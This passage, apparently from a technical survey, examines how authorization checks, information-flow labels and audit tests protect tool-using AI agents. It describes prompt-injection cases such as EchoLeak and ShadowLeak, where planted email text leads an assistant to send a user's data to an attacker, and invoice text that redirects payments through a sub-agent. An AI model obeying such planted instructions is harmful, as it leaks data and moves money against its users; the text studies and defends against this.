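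The tests left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make a travel agent favour one legitimate hotel over another. Progent can't stop these because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people stopped all of those attacks.

The matching system's results get worse quickly as tasks need more tools, because a task usually fails if any of its tools is missing. On tasks that needed three tools, the matcher accepted each necessary tool 57% of the time. If the three decisions were independent, it would accept all three in only about 19% of tasks (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 78% for these tasks, which fits that estimate. The matcher accepted 86% of the necessary tools on a public dataset whose tasks spell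 out their steps. The wrong requests in these tests were random choices, mostly from the same server as the right tool, so the results don't show how well the matcher would reject a tool that an attacker chose to look relevant.

In their 2025 work on MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more access than their tools used. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods, but its tools needed only 32. Those permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although the interface offered only reading.

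Which scope is "smallest" depends on how one counts, though. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose among the options and doesn't discuss whether there is a single best one. If the model only counts methods, a scope with one method for deleting files is smaller than a scope with two for reading them. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure, and a company that worries more about deletion than reading should do so.

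PAuth got its perfect score under favourable conditions. Sharma and colleagues rewrote the vague tasks to include every detail, and all 100 tasks then ran without approval. The 29 that needed approval in their original wording were vague or told the agent to look something up, for instance in a file. "Pay the attached invoice" is such a task, so Erin would probably be asked to approve it, which is reasonable for a payment. Adoption is a harder obstacle, because each service has to run a language model and change how it authorises calls, or the company has to put a trusted proxy in front of it.

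### Can a model be trusted to set the limits?

In all of these systems except MiniScope, a language model decides what the task needs, and models get this wrong. When Zhu and colleagues asked commercial models to choose the minimum permissions for a plan, the models found the best answer in 70–83% of cases, and open-source models in 20–34%. Depending on the model and the type of task, the chosen permissions unlocked between 1.04 and 2.19 times as many methods as necessary. (MiniScope avoids this step but depends on the agent's plan, which also comes from a model.)

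*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an attacker may be able to loosen those policies during an update by putting malicious text in a tool's results. The solver addresses the second objection only if something reviews the expansions it finds.

The best reply to the general objection is that T can only remove permissions. Even if the model makes T far too broad, the agent can't exceed S ∩ R, so the company is no worse off than with the double check alone. This holds as long as nobody loosens S or R because they are relying on T. For example, a company that gives its agents very broad tokens because it expects the policy model to narrow them is relying on the model's guess instead of a fixed limit.

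These systems also block whatever they don't recognise, so many of a model's mistakes lead to refusals rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that a faulty rule would let a fraudulent payment through only if it happened to match the attacker's account number and amount. This argument is convincing for rules that specify exact operations, but much less so for a rule like "allow edits to supplier records", where one mistake permits every possible edit.

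A team that gets too many refusals will probably widen the limits or switch them off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that evaluations report false denials, user burden and delay alongside the attacks prevented. Of the four systems here, only Progent and PAuth have published results that cover both attacks and some measure of blocked or interrupted work.

All of this does little to prevent mistakes from misread instructions. If the agent's model treats two similar companies as duplicates, the model that writes the rules may interpret the instruction the same way and permit the deletion. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. For Erin's request, the restatement should list the records the agent plans to delete, because "I will remove the duplicate suppliers" would only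 repeat her request.

### Approval by habit

The other objection is that users may approve actions without checking them. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks took at least three tool calls and 26 took at least five. They argue that users who have to confirm every call can't realistically check the details and so turn on automatic approval. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse because more detailed questions might lead people to approve everything unread.

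One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Only 6% of Progent's rule updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one clearly limited request.

Progent's 1.0% result comes from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user who doesn't read the questions. Three further attacks on the model that updates the rules raised the success rate only slightly. No attack succeeded with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. Real reviewers will do worse, so a company shouldn't make them its main defence.

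The wording of the question also matters. "Allow the agent to update supplier records?" gives Erin little reason to refuse. She is more likely to stop the fraud if the screen shows that the agent would change Northgate's account from the one ending 4821 to one ending 7730, and that the new number comes from invoice 4417. The enforcement point should write this text from the actual call, because the planted instruction might also affect a description written by the agent.

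Even then, Erin can't tell from the screen whether Northgate has changed banks. She has to phone the company at the number already in its record, not the one on the invoice. For changes like this, the service can also require a second employee's approval, so that one person clicking out of habit can't approve the change alone.

The approval step also has to stay on. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for ServiceNow's agents, recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a user reviews each action first. But Now Assist has a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. An administrator who turns it on removes the review from every agent that has an unsupervised tool.

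## Where data may go after a permitted read

The double check determines whether an agent may obtain data for its user, but not who may receive the data next. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a salary file need not include permission to post its contents to colleagues.

### A finance chief's agent in a shared channel

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, describes a finance chief who puts an agent in a Slack channel. The agent signs in with his credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget, the agent retrieves executive salaries as well, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, credits the scenario to an OpenID Foundation white paper.

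Part of the fault is that the service chose the wrong requester and should have checked the analyst's rights instead. But correcting that isn't enough. Suppose the finance chief, Frank, asks the question himself. The other members of the channel are Grace, who runs the personnel department, and Alice, Bob and Erin.

| Document | Who may read it | Filter by Frank's rights | Filter by all five members' rights |
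|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay budget | All five | posted | posted |
| Hiring plan | Frank, Grace, Erin | posted | withheld |
| Executive salaries | Frank, Grace | posted | withheld |

The agent's token covers all three documents and Frank may open them, so every read passes both checks. Alice, Bob and Erin then see the salaries in the channel. If Erin had asked, filtering by her rights would have withheld the salaries, but Alice and Bob would still have seen the hiring plan.

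Kolhe's remedy is to use the intersection of all the recipients' rights:

S ∩ R(Frank) ∩ R(Grace) ∩ R(Alice) ∩ R(Bob) ∩ R(Erin)

One proposal is for the system to work out what everyone in the audience is allowed to see before the agent retrieves anything. The agent then can't leak salaries, for example, to people who aren't allowed to see them, because it never has them. Software that scans finished answers for sensitive data works later and may miss something. But filtering before retrieval requires knowing the audience in advance, so it doesn't help when an agent reads a file for a private task and posts about it an hour later.

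It also makes the agent less useful, because the member with the fewest rights sets the limit for everyone. If each member could open 90% of the company's documents, independently of the others, all five could open only 59% of them, and in a channel of twenty only 12%. Real colleagues' rights overlap more than that, but one outside contractor in the channel could leave the agent with almost no documents to draw on. Frank would then get less from his agent than from opening the files himself, and he might ask for the filter to be switched off.

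A reasonable compromise is for the agent to post the total in the channel and send Frank the rest privately. The channel message must not reveal what was withheld. If the agent wrote "I can't discuss the planned redundancies here", Alice, Bob and Erin would learn most of what they weren't supposed to know.

### When someone joins later

Suppose that on Monday the channel contains only Frank, Grace and Erin. The agent posts the hiring plan, which all three may read. Alice joins on Wednesday and scrolls back to the post. The intersection of the members' rights was correct when the agent posted, but it did not include Alice's rights.

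If Alice asks for a recap instead of scrolling back, the agent can answer from the earlier conversation without calling any service, so no permission check runs.

The agent could post a link to the plan instead of its contents. The service would then check each person's rights when they open it, including anyone who joins later or has lost access since Monday. However, nobody could read the answer in the channel itself. The agent could instead limit its answers to what everyone eligible to join may see, but in an open channel everyone in the company is eligible. In either case, when the membership changes, the agent should drop the old conversation from its working context or check the new member's rights to everything that conversation drew on.

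### EchoLeak: a permitted read and an attacker's server

Data can also reach people outside the channel if the agent includes it in a web request, for instance as part of the address of an image or link. Whoever runs the server at that address then receives the data.

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose data after the assistant had read it. Copilot searches a user's mail and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers sent an email containing instructions. Without any action by the user, Copilot followed them, retrieved data from outside that email and encoded it in an outbound request that an attacker could observe.

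*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a publication date of 11 June 2025 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw's score in the US vulnerability database was 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

Kolhe notes that Copilot was using the victim's permissions and that the victim was allowed to read the files. A double check on each read would therefore have allowed it. The missing control was on where the data could be sent. Microsoft's record, as copied in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, classes the flaw as a form of injection.

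Recipient intersection would have helped only if the system had counted the attacker's server as a recipient. Kolhe presents EchoLeak as one of four flaws from 2025 in which authorized retrieval was followed by disclosure to unauthorized recipients. The ServiceNow impersonation flaw described earlier, another of the four, fits this pattern badly. The attacker appeared to be the victim, so a recipient check would have approved the attacker under the victim's name.

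Another of his cases shows that a list of approved destinations needs maintenance. Salesforce's Agentforce trusted a web domain whose registration had expired, and buying the domain cost $5.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, caused the research agent to send data from a user's Gmail in a request from the agent's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* observes that the user's browser and their company's monitoring might therefore show no trace of the request. The company's gateway can't block it either, so the vendor has to check the destination.

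### Memory, indexes and reports

Data can also reach the wrong person through a copy. The original service may protect its own records perfectly, but it receives no request when someone reads the copy.

*Shared memory.* Frank privately asks the agent to plan a smaller support team, and the agent saves a note that four support jobs will be cut in January. If all users share one memory, the agent may retrieve that note a week later when Bob, who works in support, asks whether to train a new colleague. Separate memory for each user is the safer default. If people need to share notes, the system should record each note's sources and check the current user's rights to all of them before passing the note to the model. A note based only on what Frank typed has no source document to check, so it should be available only to Frank until he shares it.

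A company's search index copies text from many services so that an agent can search them together. The program that builds the index may use app-only access, because it has to read everything. If the program copies the text without the list of people who may open each document, a search on Bob's behalf can return a paragraph from the salary file even though he has no right to open it.

The index can store with each passage a list of who may read it, but the list may be out of date by the time Bob searches. A practical arrangement is to use the stored lists to narrow the search, then check with the original services that Bob can currently read the few passages that remain. Both steps have to happen before the model reads the passages. Applying the stored lists only to the ten best matches is also a mistake, because if Bob may read just one of those, he gets one result even when he may read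 fifty other relevant passages.

Alice's nightly agent reads repositories A and B and saves a report on their failed builds in B. Anyone who may read B but not A can now find out about A's failed builds. The company should save the report where exactly the people who may read both repositories can read it, or write a separate report for each repository.

Zhou and Zhang mention systems that address parts of this problem. AirGapAgent limits the private data that a conversation receives, IsolateGPT separates the contexts of different applications, and GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

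### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* generalises the rule for the nightly report. It gives each piece of data a label and carries the label through to everything the agent makes from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a label with two parts. One part lists the people who may read the data. The other records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, since untrusted data may contain text planted by an attacker.

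If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and *z* is untrusted if either source is. Before the agent sends *z* to a set of recipients M, the system checks that

M ⊆ readers(z)

Only Frank and Grace may read a message based on both the hiring plan and the executive salaries. The channel has five members, so the message fails the check. This gives the same protection as recipient intersection, but applies it when the message is released. The agent can therefore use the salaries in private work for Frank but cannot post them in the channel afterwards.

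This rule would also have blocked the copying in the ServiceNow ticket attack, because the test user could read the ticket that received the copy.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so once the salary file is in the conversation, any later sentence might depend on it. The safe course is to give the whole conversation the label {Frank, Grace}, but then the agent can't post even a lunch invitation to the channel.

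### How Fides and CaMeL attach and test labels

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's sight. If Frank asked it to summarise the salary file and post the summary, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls a tool to read the file. Trusted code around the tool attaches a label to the result, or separate labels to its fields.
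2. If a label is more restrictive than the conversation's, Fides stores that data in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a new variable, with a label that combines the labels of everything used to make it.
4. The main model requests a call that posts the summary. Fides fills in the text and tests the labels against the policy for that tool.
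5. If the policy requires every member of the channel to be a permitted reader, Fides blocks the call and informs the main model, which can try something else.

The main model may open a variable when it needs the contents to decide what to do, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. To limit this, Fides can restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy can treat such a short answer as safe to act on. That makes sense for injected instructions, which don't fit into one word, but it is less safe for secrets, because a yes or no can reveal, for example, whether the chief executive earns over a million.

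CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's main model writes a plan from the user's request, as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, to extract items such as an address from an email. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. (CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they are not the unforgeable references that Hardy meant.) Before each tool call, a Python function written for that tool checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

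A planted instruction can therefore change a value in CaMeL, but not the plan. The drawback is that the plan can't adapt to what the agent finds. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan, so the system can reject some unsafe plans before any tool runs. Tests that depend on who may read a particular value can only be done while the program is running.

Microsoft has since released Fides as part of its Agent Framework and describes that version's confidentiality labels as public, private and user-identity. A team that needs the five-person test should check whether those labels can represent a list of readers.

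### What the evaluations found

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks and injected instructions also used to test Progent. They ran 97 user tasks in four settings, with GPT-4o as the model. "Basic" is an ordinary agent that reads everything directly. The percentages are the shares of tasks completed with no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
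|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks with either agent, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost work. A stronger model also helped, and with OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

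AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides with checks, rather than zero. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them, either because the policy permitted the action or because the planted text only changed the wording of an answer. No attack broke the policy, but planted text could still have some effect.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measures how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. The researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like Fides because they counted every blocked action as a failure while letting the undefended agent act freely. With the o3-mini model, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while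 Fides needed about 19. Fides completed 50.1% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent.

Their new system, Prudentia, raised this to 59.1% by telling the main model about the labels and policies so it could plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

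The evidence on CaMeL is more mixed. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give it a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, but their reference for the figure lists a different paper, so the number deserves some caution. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports results on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With every model tested, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL also completed no tasks, so its security there has little practical value.

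*AutoDojo* didn't repeat the test, because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools. The paper classes only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, so a plan written before the agent reads anything probably suits the other 42 badly. *AgentDyn* reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks also struggled on its tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formalises the same approach, also reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task can't run unless the developer loosens the rules.

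All of these benchmarks measure resistance to planted instructions. They provide little evidence about an honest answer that reaches the wrong colleague.

### What the labels have to get right

Costa and colleagues gave Fides very accurate labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which nobody can do for attacks that haven't happened yet. For emails, they treated the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, but they acknowledge that an email may have been shared more widely. In that case the label is too strict and blocks harmless work. A label that is too loose is worse, because a salary file labeled "all staff" passes every later check.

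The safest source for a label listing who may read the data is the permission record of the service that holds the data. Because the label is a copy of that record, the system should look up the readers again before releasing the data, in case somebody has lost access.

The label must also stay with the data whenever one agent passes it to another. If an agent pastes the data into an ordinary message, the label may disappear. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tests this design on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

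Fides normally checks labels before tool calls and treats the final reply to the user as harmless. That is reasonable when only Frank can see the reply, but in a shared channel the reply itself releases the data to everyone there. Costa and colleagues note that the system can also check replies, and an agent whose replies are visible to others needs this check switched on.

Fides also doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choices. In Tallam and Miller's example, a loop sends one request for each unit of a secret number. Each request contains nothing confidential, but anyone who counts them learns the number. Preventing all such leaks would mean forbidding most outside actions once the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

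### Facts inferred from permitted records

Even perfect labels don't protect a secret that can be worked out from records the user may read. Suppose everyone in the company may see each department's headcount and average salary. In May a department has 10 people with an average salary of $60,000, and in June it has 11 with an average of $62,000. Total pay rose from $600,000 to $682,000, so the new employee earns $82,000 if nobody else's pay changed. The answer is labeled "all staff" because all its sources are.

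TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the vendor Token Security, gives a hypothetical example from retail. An AI sales assistant has no access to personal details, but when someone asks which customers are likely to cancel, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories into a list of specific people.

The title overstates the case. A patient employee with the same access could do the same calculations, and access control still keeps the agent out of the payroll itself. But the agent needs less effort, since it can compare every pair of monthly reports in seconds, and it may do so even when nobody has asked for a person's salary.

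The remedies are partial. The company can stop publishing averages for small groups or publish them less often, though withholding averages for groups under ten wouldn't have helped here. It can forbid an agent to combine certain sources in one task. It can also label some kinds of answer more strictly than their sources, so that any list of named customers goes only to the retention team. Someone has to anticipate each case, as with forbidden pairs of actions.

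### Who may permit a release

Sometimes Frank has a good reason to show the channel something its members can't open. Security researchers call this kind of deliberate relaxation *declassification*, and the system needs a rule about who may do it.

By default, Kolluri and colleagues' experiments let a tool send data if all the recipients are allowed to read it, *or* if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. So if Frank tells the agent to post the salaries and the conversation contains no text from outsiders, the post goes through even if some people in the channel aren't allowed to read them. The rule treats a trusted request as intentional. It stops a stranger from sending the salaries through Frank's agent, but it doesn't stop Frank from posting them because he forgot who is in the channel. To prevent that, a company has to require the recipient check for every send.

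When the policy blocks a call, Prudentia can ask a person to approve it. It has no option to declassify a document permanently, because Kolluri and colleagues think that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. They let a confirmation of trust apply more broadly. If Frank confirms that an email containing ten tasks is genuine, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

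It still matters who gives the approval. If the agent's user can always approve, Erin could with one click show Alice and Bob the hiring plan, which she is allowed to read but perhaps not to share. Zhou and Zhang make a related point about a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. Even a clear "yes" counts only if the source has the authority to give it.

The double check can handle this if the service treats "release the hiring plan to this channel" as a separate action. The agent's token must permit the release, and the approver must have the right to share the plan, not only to read it. If Erin lacks that right, the request can go to Grace, who should see the document's name and the names of the channel members who can't open it.

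## Testing that both checks hold

An auditor can test both checks without reading the service's code by sending requests that should fail and seeing whether they do. The auditor needs a few test accounts, some disposable objects, and permission to change both the token's scope and the accounts' rights.

A script should send the requests, not a language model. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, used scripted requests to test access checks and points out that a live model may never attempt a given attack. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether the service would have stopped the attack. The auditor should also inspect the object after each request, because a service can return an error and still make the change. Liu's test services recorded the target and content of every write for this purpose.

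### Four combinations for each operation

Each operation needs four tests, one for each combination of scope and user right. Alice's original rights and token provide three of the four tests for writing. For the fourth, the auditor adds a repository D that neither her rights nor the token covers.

| Write to | In S? | In R? | Expected result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
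| B | yes | yes | allowed | The service refuses too much, so the other three refusals prove little |
| A | no | yes | refused | The scope check is missing or too coarse |
| C | yes | no | refused | The rights check is missing, too weak, or uses somebody else's rights |
| D | no | no | refused | This route has no checks, or the service treats missing records as permission |

The tests on A and C are the most informative. Either check alone would block the write to D, so a refusal there doesn't show that both work.

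If the write to C succeeds, the auditor still has to find out why. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on access control in web applications, gives four conditions for a valid check on an object. The check must act for the authenticated caller, concern the object the request actually reaches, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation.

The auditor can test these conditions one at a time. Carol has permission to write to C, so if removing that permission makes Alice's request fail, the service was checking Carol's rights instead of Alice's. Alice has permission to read C, so if removing that permission stops her write, the service was only checking whether she had any access to C. If the log records a refusal but the file has changed, the service ran the check but didn't stop the request.

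A service with 20 operations needs 4 × 20 = 80 of these tests, and only 20 of the requests should succeed.

### Six further tests

The 80 tests use one user, one agent and fixed permissions. Six more tests cover cases where a service may use the wrong user, an old answer or an incomplete check.

| Situation | Expected result | Fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes to B through the agent, then Bob, who may not write to B, asks the same agent to do it | The service refuses Bob's request | The agent or service reuses Alice's connection, session or approval |
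| Alice loses her right to write to B while the agent is working | Writes fail once the stated maximum delay has passed | The service relies on an old copy of her rights |
| Alice gains the right to write to C after consenting | The plain double check allows the write, and the stricter rule refuses it until she consents again | Under the plain rule, her rights are out of date. Under the stricter one, the company didn't keep or use her rights at the time of the grant |
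| An agent limited to reading B passes a write to a sub-agent that may write there | The service refuses | The first agent's limit was lost in the handover |
| One request changes A, B and C | The service refuses everything or changes only B, whichever its documentation promises | It checks only the first object, or only the folder |
| The permission service is unavailable | The service refuses once any cached answers expire | It treats an error as approval |

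The auditor should run the second-user test while Alice's session is open and again after she logs off. If Bob succeeds only while she is logged in, the service may be accepting any delegator instead of the right one. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists other causes, including shared credential caches and server processes that keep one customer's data when they start serving another. At least one test user should therefore belong to a different company.

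To test the removed right, the auditor should remove only that right and leave Alice's account active. Disabling the whole account is not enough, because some services check for an active staff session but not whether that person's access to a particular customer has ended. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 100 bug reports, describes such services. In one case, involving Shopify, staff could still open a customer's personal information after the customer's removal.

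The agent should also have unfinished work when she loses the right. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent may have already used its token to get another token, start a long-running job, or approve a prepared change that runs without the token being checked again. The auditor can set up one of each beforehand and check that none writes to B afterwards.

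The sub-agent test recreates an example in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A user gives an agent read-only access to summarise invoices, and text in one invoice asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays, so a test that checked only the credential would pass despite the unauthorised payment.

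Running all six for every operation adds 120 tests, for a total of 200. If agents can reach the service by three routes, such as its programming interface, a tool server and a command line, the total is 600. A script can run most of them, although the delay tests take longer. A team that can't run them all should keep all 80 basic tests, since a service may check one operation properly and omit the check for another. It should run the other six once for each piece of code that several operations share.

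The auditor should also confirm that the tests can fail. If they still pass with the rights check switched off, they don't test that check. Liu ran 16 comparisons, removing checks one at a time from copies of the software to see what each one prevented.

### Measuring revocation delay

To find out how long an agent can use a right after its removal, the auditor can measure the delay directly:

1. Send the same harmless request several times a second, using a right that Alice has.
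2. After a random wait, remove the right and note the time.
3. Keep sending requests until several minutes pass without a success.
4. Subtract the time of removal from the time of the last success.
5. Restore the right, wait until the request works again, and repeat.

The measurement should continue after the first refusal, because the next request may reach a server with an older copy of the permissions and succeed.

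Aikido Security used this method on deleted Google API keys, credentials for programs. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the researchers ran ten trials over two days, sending three to five requests a second. The keys kept working after deletion for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that Google's console showed each key as deleted immediately, so an administrator would have had no reason to suspect a delay.

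The delay also varied with the server's location and the type of credential. Aikido measured about one minute for a newer kind of Gemini key and about five seconds for service account keys. The same method can be used to test the rights check, but these figures don't apply to it because the trials deleted credentials rather than changing a user's rights.

The report should give both the median and the worst case. At the 30 calls a minute assumed earlier, an agent can make about 480 further calls in 16 minutes and 690 in 23 minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates the maximum damage in the same way.

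A single trial can be misleading. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured a system that checked for revocations every five seconds and found a mean delay of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2. A revocation made just before a check takes effect almost at once, while one made just after takes about five seconds, so the auditor should remove the right at random moments. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports that a system refused an attacker's valid token within 303 milliseconds of a suspicious login, but cautions that this was a single observation.

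Even ten trials don't establish the maximum delay, because an eleventh trial under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all ten. The auditor should therefore compare the results with the limit the design is supposed to guarantee, and investigate any trial that exceeds it.

### What 300 refusals show

A service may have millions of objects, so the auditor can't try every forbidden request. Suppose the auditor draws 300 at random from all the forbidden requests, and the service refuses every one. If a share p of forbidden requests would succeed, the chance of seeing no successes in n draws is

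(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At higher failure rates, the chance is even smaller. So an auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula in its survey of MCP servers. None of the 14,353 servers it scanned had both of two particular faults, so it puts the upper limit at 0.03%.

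This limit is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose one forbidden request in 5,000 succeeds because a developer forgot the check on an old export function. A random sample of 300 requests would miss the flaw about 94% of the time, but an attacker who finds that function in the documentation can exploit it every time. Random requests to the service would also have missed the GitHub flaw described earlier (CVE-2022-23741), because exploiting it required the attacker to install a malicious app.

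Random sampling is better for finding common faults, such as folders with bad permission records, than rare ones. To find rare faults, the auditor should list every operation and route, then deliberately test the unusual ones, including exports, old interfaces and requests with empty fields.

### What to log

The tests show whether the service made the right decision, but the log has to show how it made it. Each entry needs these fields:

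| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time and request ID | To match the entry to one request |
| User | To see whose rights the service checked |
| Agent | To see which agent made the call, and for whom it was working if another agent passed on the task |
| Operation and object ID | To confirm that the check covered the object that changed |
| Result of the scope check, with the version of the grant | To find an outdated or overly broad grant |
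| Result of the rights check | To tell a missing right from a missing scope |
| Age of the rights consulted | To find out whether the answer came from an old copy |
| Decision and reason | To compare the checks with what the service did |

The age of the rights data used in a check helps locate a delay. Suppose Alice loses her right to write to B at 10:07:00, but a write succeeds at 10:07:40. If the log entry for that write shows that the service used rights data 270 seconds old, a cache is the likely cause. If the service read its own records at the time of the write, the change hadn't yet reached those records.

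The log should include a result for both checks even when the first one refuses the request. The pseudocode given earlier stops at the first refusal, so in that case the log should record the second check as "not run". On a test system, the auditor can make both checks run every time.

In Liu's tests, a log is sufficient only if it records the current attempt, because an entry from an earlier, legitimate call can look like evidence that the check ran. If the service rejects a request before identifying the user, the log entry should list the user as unknown. Tokens and file contents don't belong in the log, since the people who read it may have no right to see them.

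### What studies of deployed tool servers found

Public measurements of deployed systems mostly concern MCP servers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 servers and made live calls where the code was inconclusive. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contacted servers on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also contacted servers on the internet and tested the tools on many of those servers.

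| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers, mainly by code analysis | 46.4% had no authorization check, or reused an earlier approval without properly checking the caller |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | 91.8% had no OAuth |
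| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 scanned servers | 1.57% appeared to take excessive authority or forward a caller's token, or about 0.75% after correction for scanner errors |

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing for the problem described here. In the typical case, a legitimate user authorises a server, which keeps the approval and applies it to anyone who can reach it. Some Slack servers, for example, log in once at startup with a powerful token and use it for every call, so Slack can't identify who is making each request.

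The 46.4% figure is approximate. The study's category breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, and the share among those is closer to 53%. Even among classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 35% were secure.

About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample had either no authentication or a fixed credential, which may not identify the user. This isn't always a fault, since a server with only one user may not need to identify that user. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) also points out that the same server may have to serve both people and automated jobs. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were for tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

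A server's use of OAuth doesn't show that its checks work either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 authentication flaws, with at least one in every server. They could test only reachable servers that let new clients register automatically, so the sample wasn't random.

Such measurements go out of date quickly. In Padilla's results, 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. A company should repeat its own tests whenever a tool server changes, instead of relying on a past audit.

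None of these studies removed a user's right and tried the request again. They show that many servers lack the information needed for a rights check, but not how many of the others perform one correctly.

### Actions that remain possible

Benchmarks for agents often record what the agent tried to do, which can make a badly protected service look safe. Suppose the service checks only the token's scope, and Alice asks her agent to fix a typo in B. If the agent edits only B, a benchmark that counts attempted violations records none. But the service would also have let the agent write to C, which Alice has no right to edit, and a different model, or the same one following a planted instruction, might try.

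Let E be the set of actions that the service would actually carry out for this agent and user. If the double check works, E equals S ∩ R. A benchmark can measure two kinds of error:

- E − (S ∩ R) contains the forbidden actions that remain possible. In this example it contains "write C".
- (S ∩ R) − E contains the permitted actions that the service wrongly refuses.

A script can measure both by trying each action on a fresh copy of the test system after the agent finishes. Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks examine unused permissions as well as the agent's behaviour. They also recommend introducing failures that may never occur in an ordinary run, such as two retries arriving together while someone revokes the grant.

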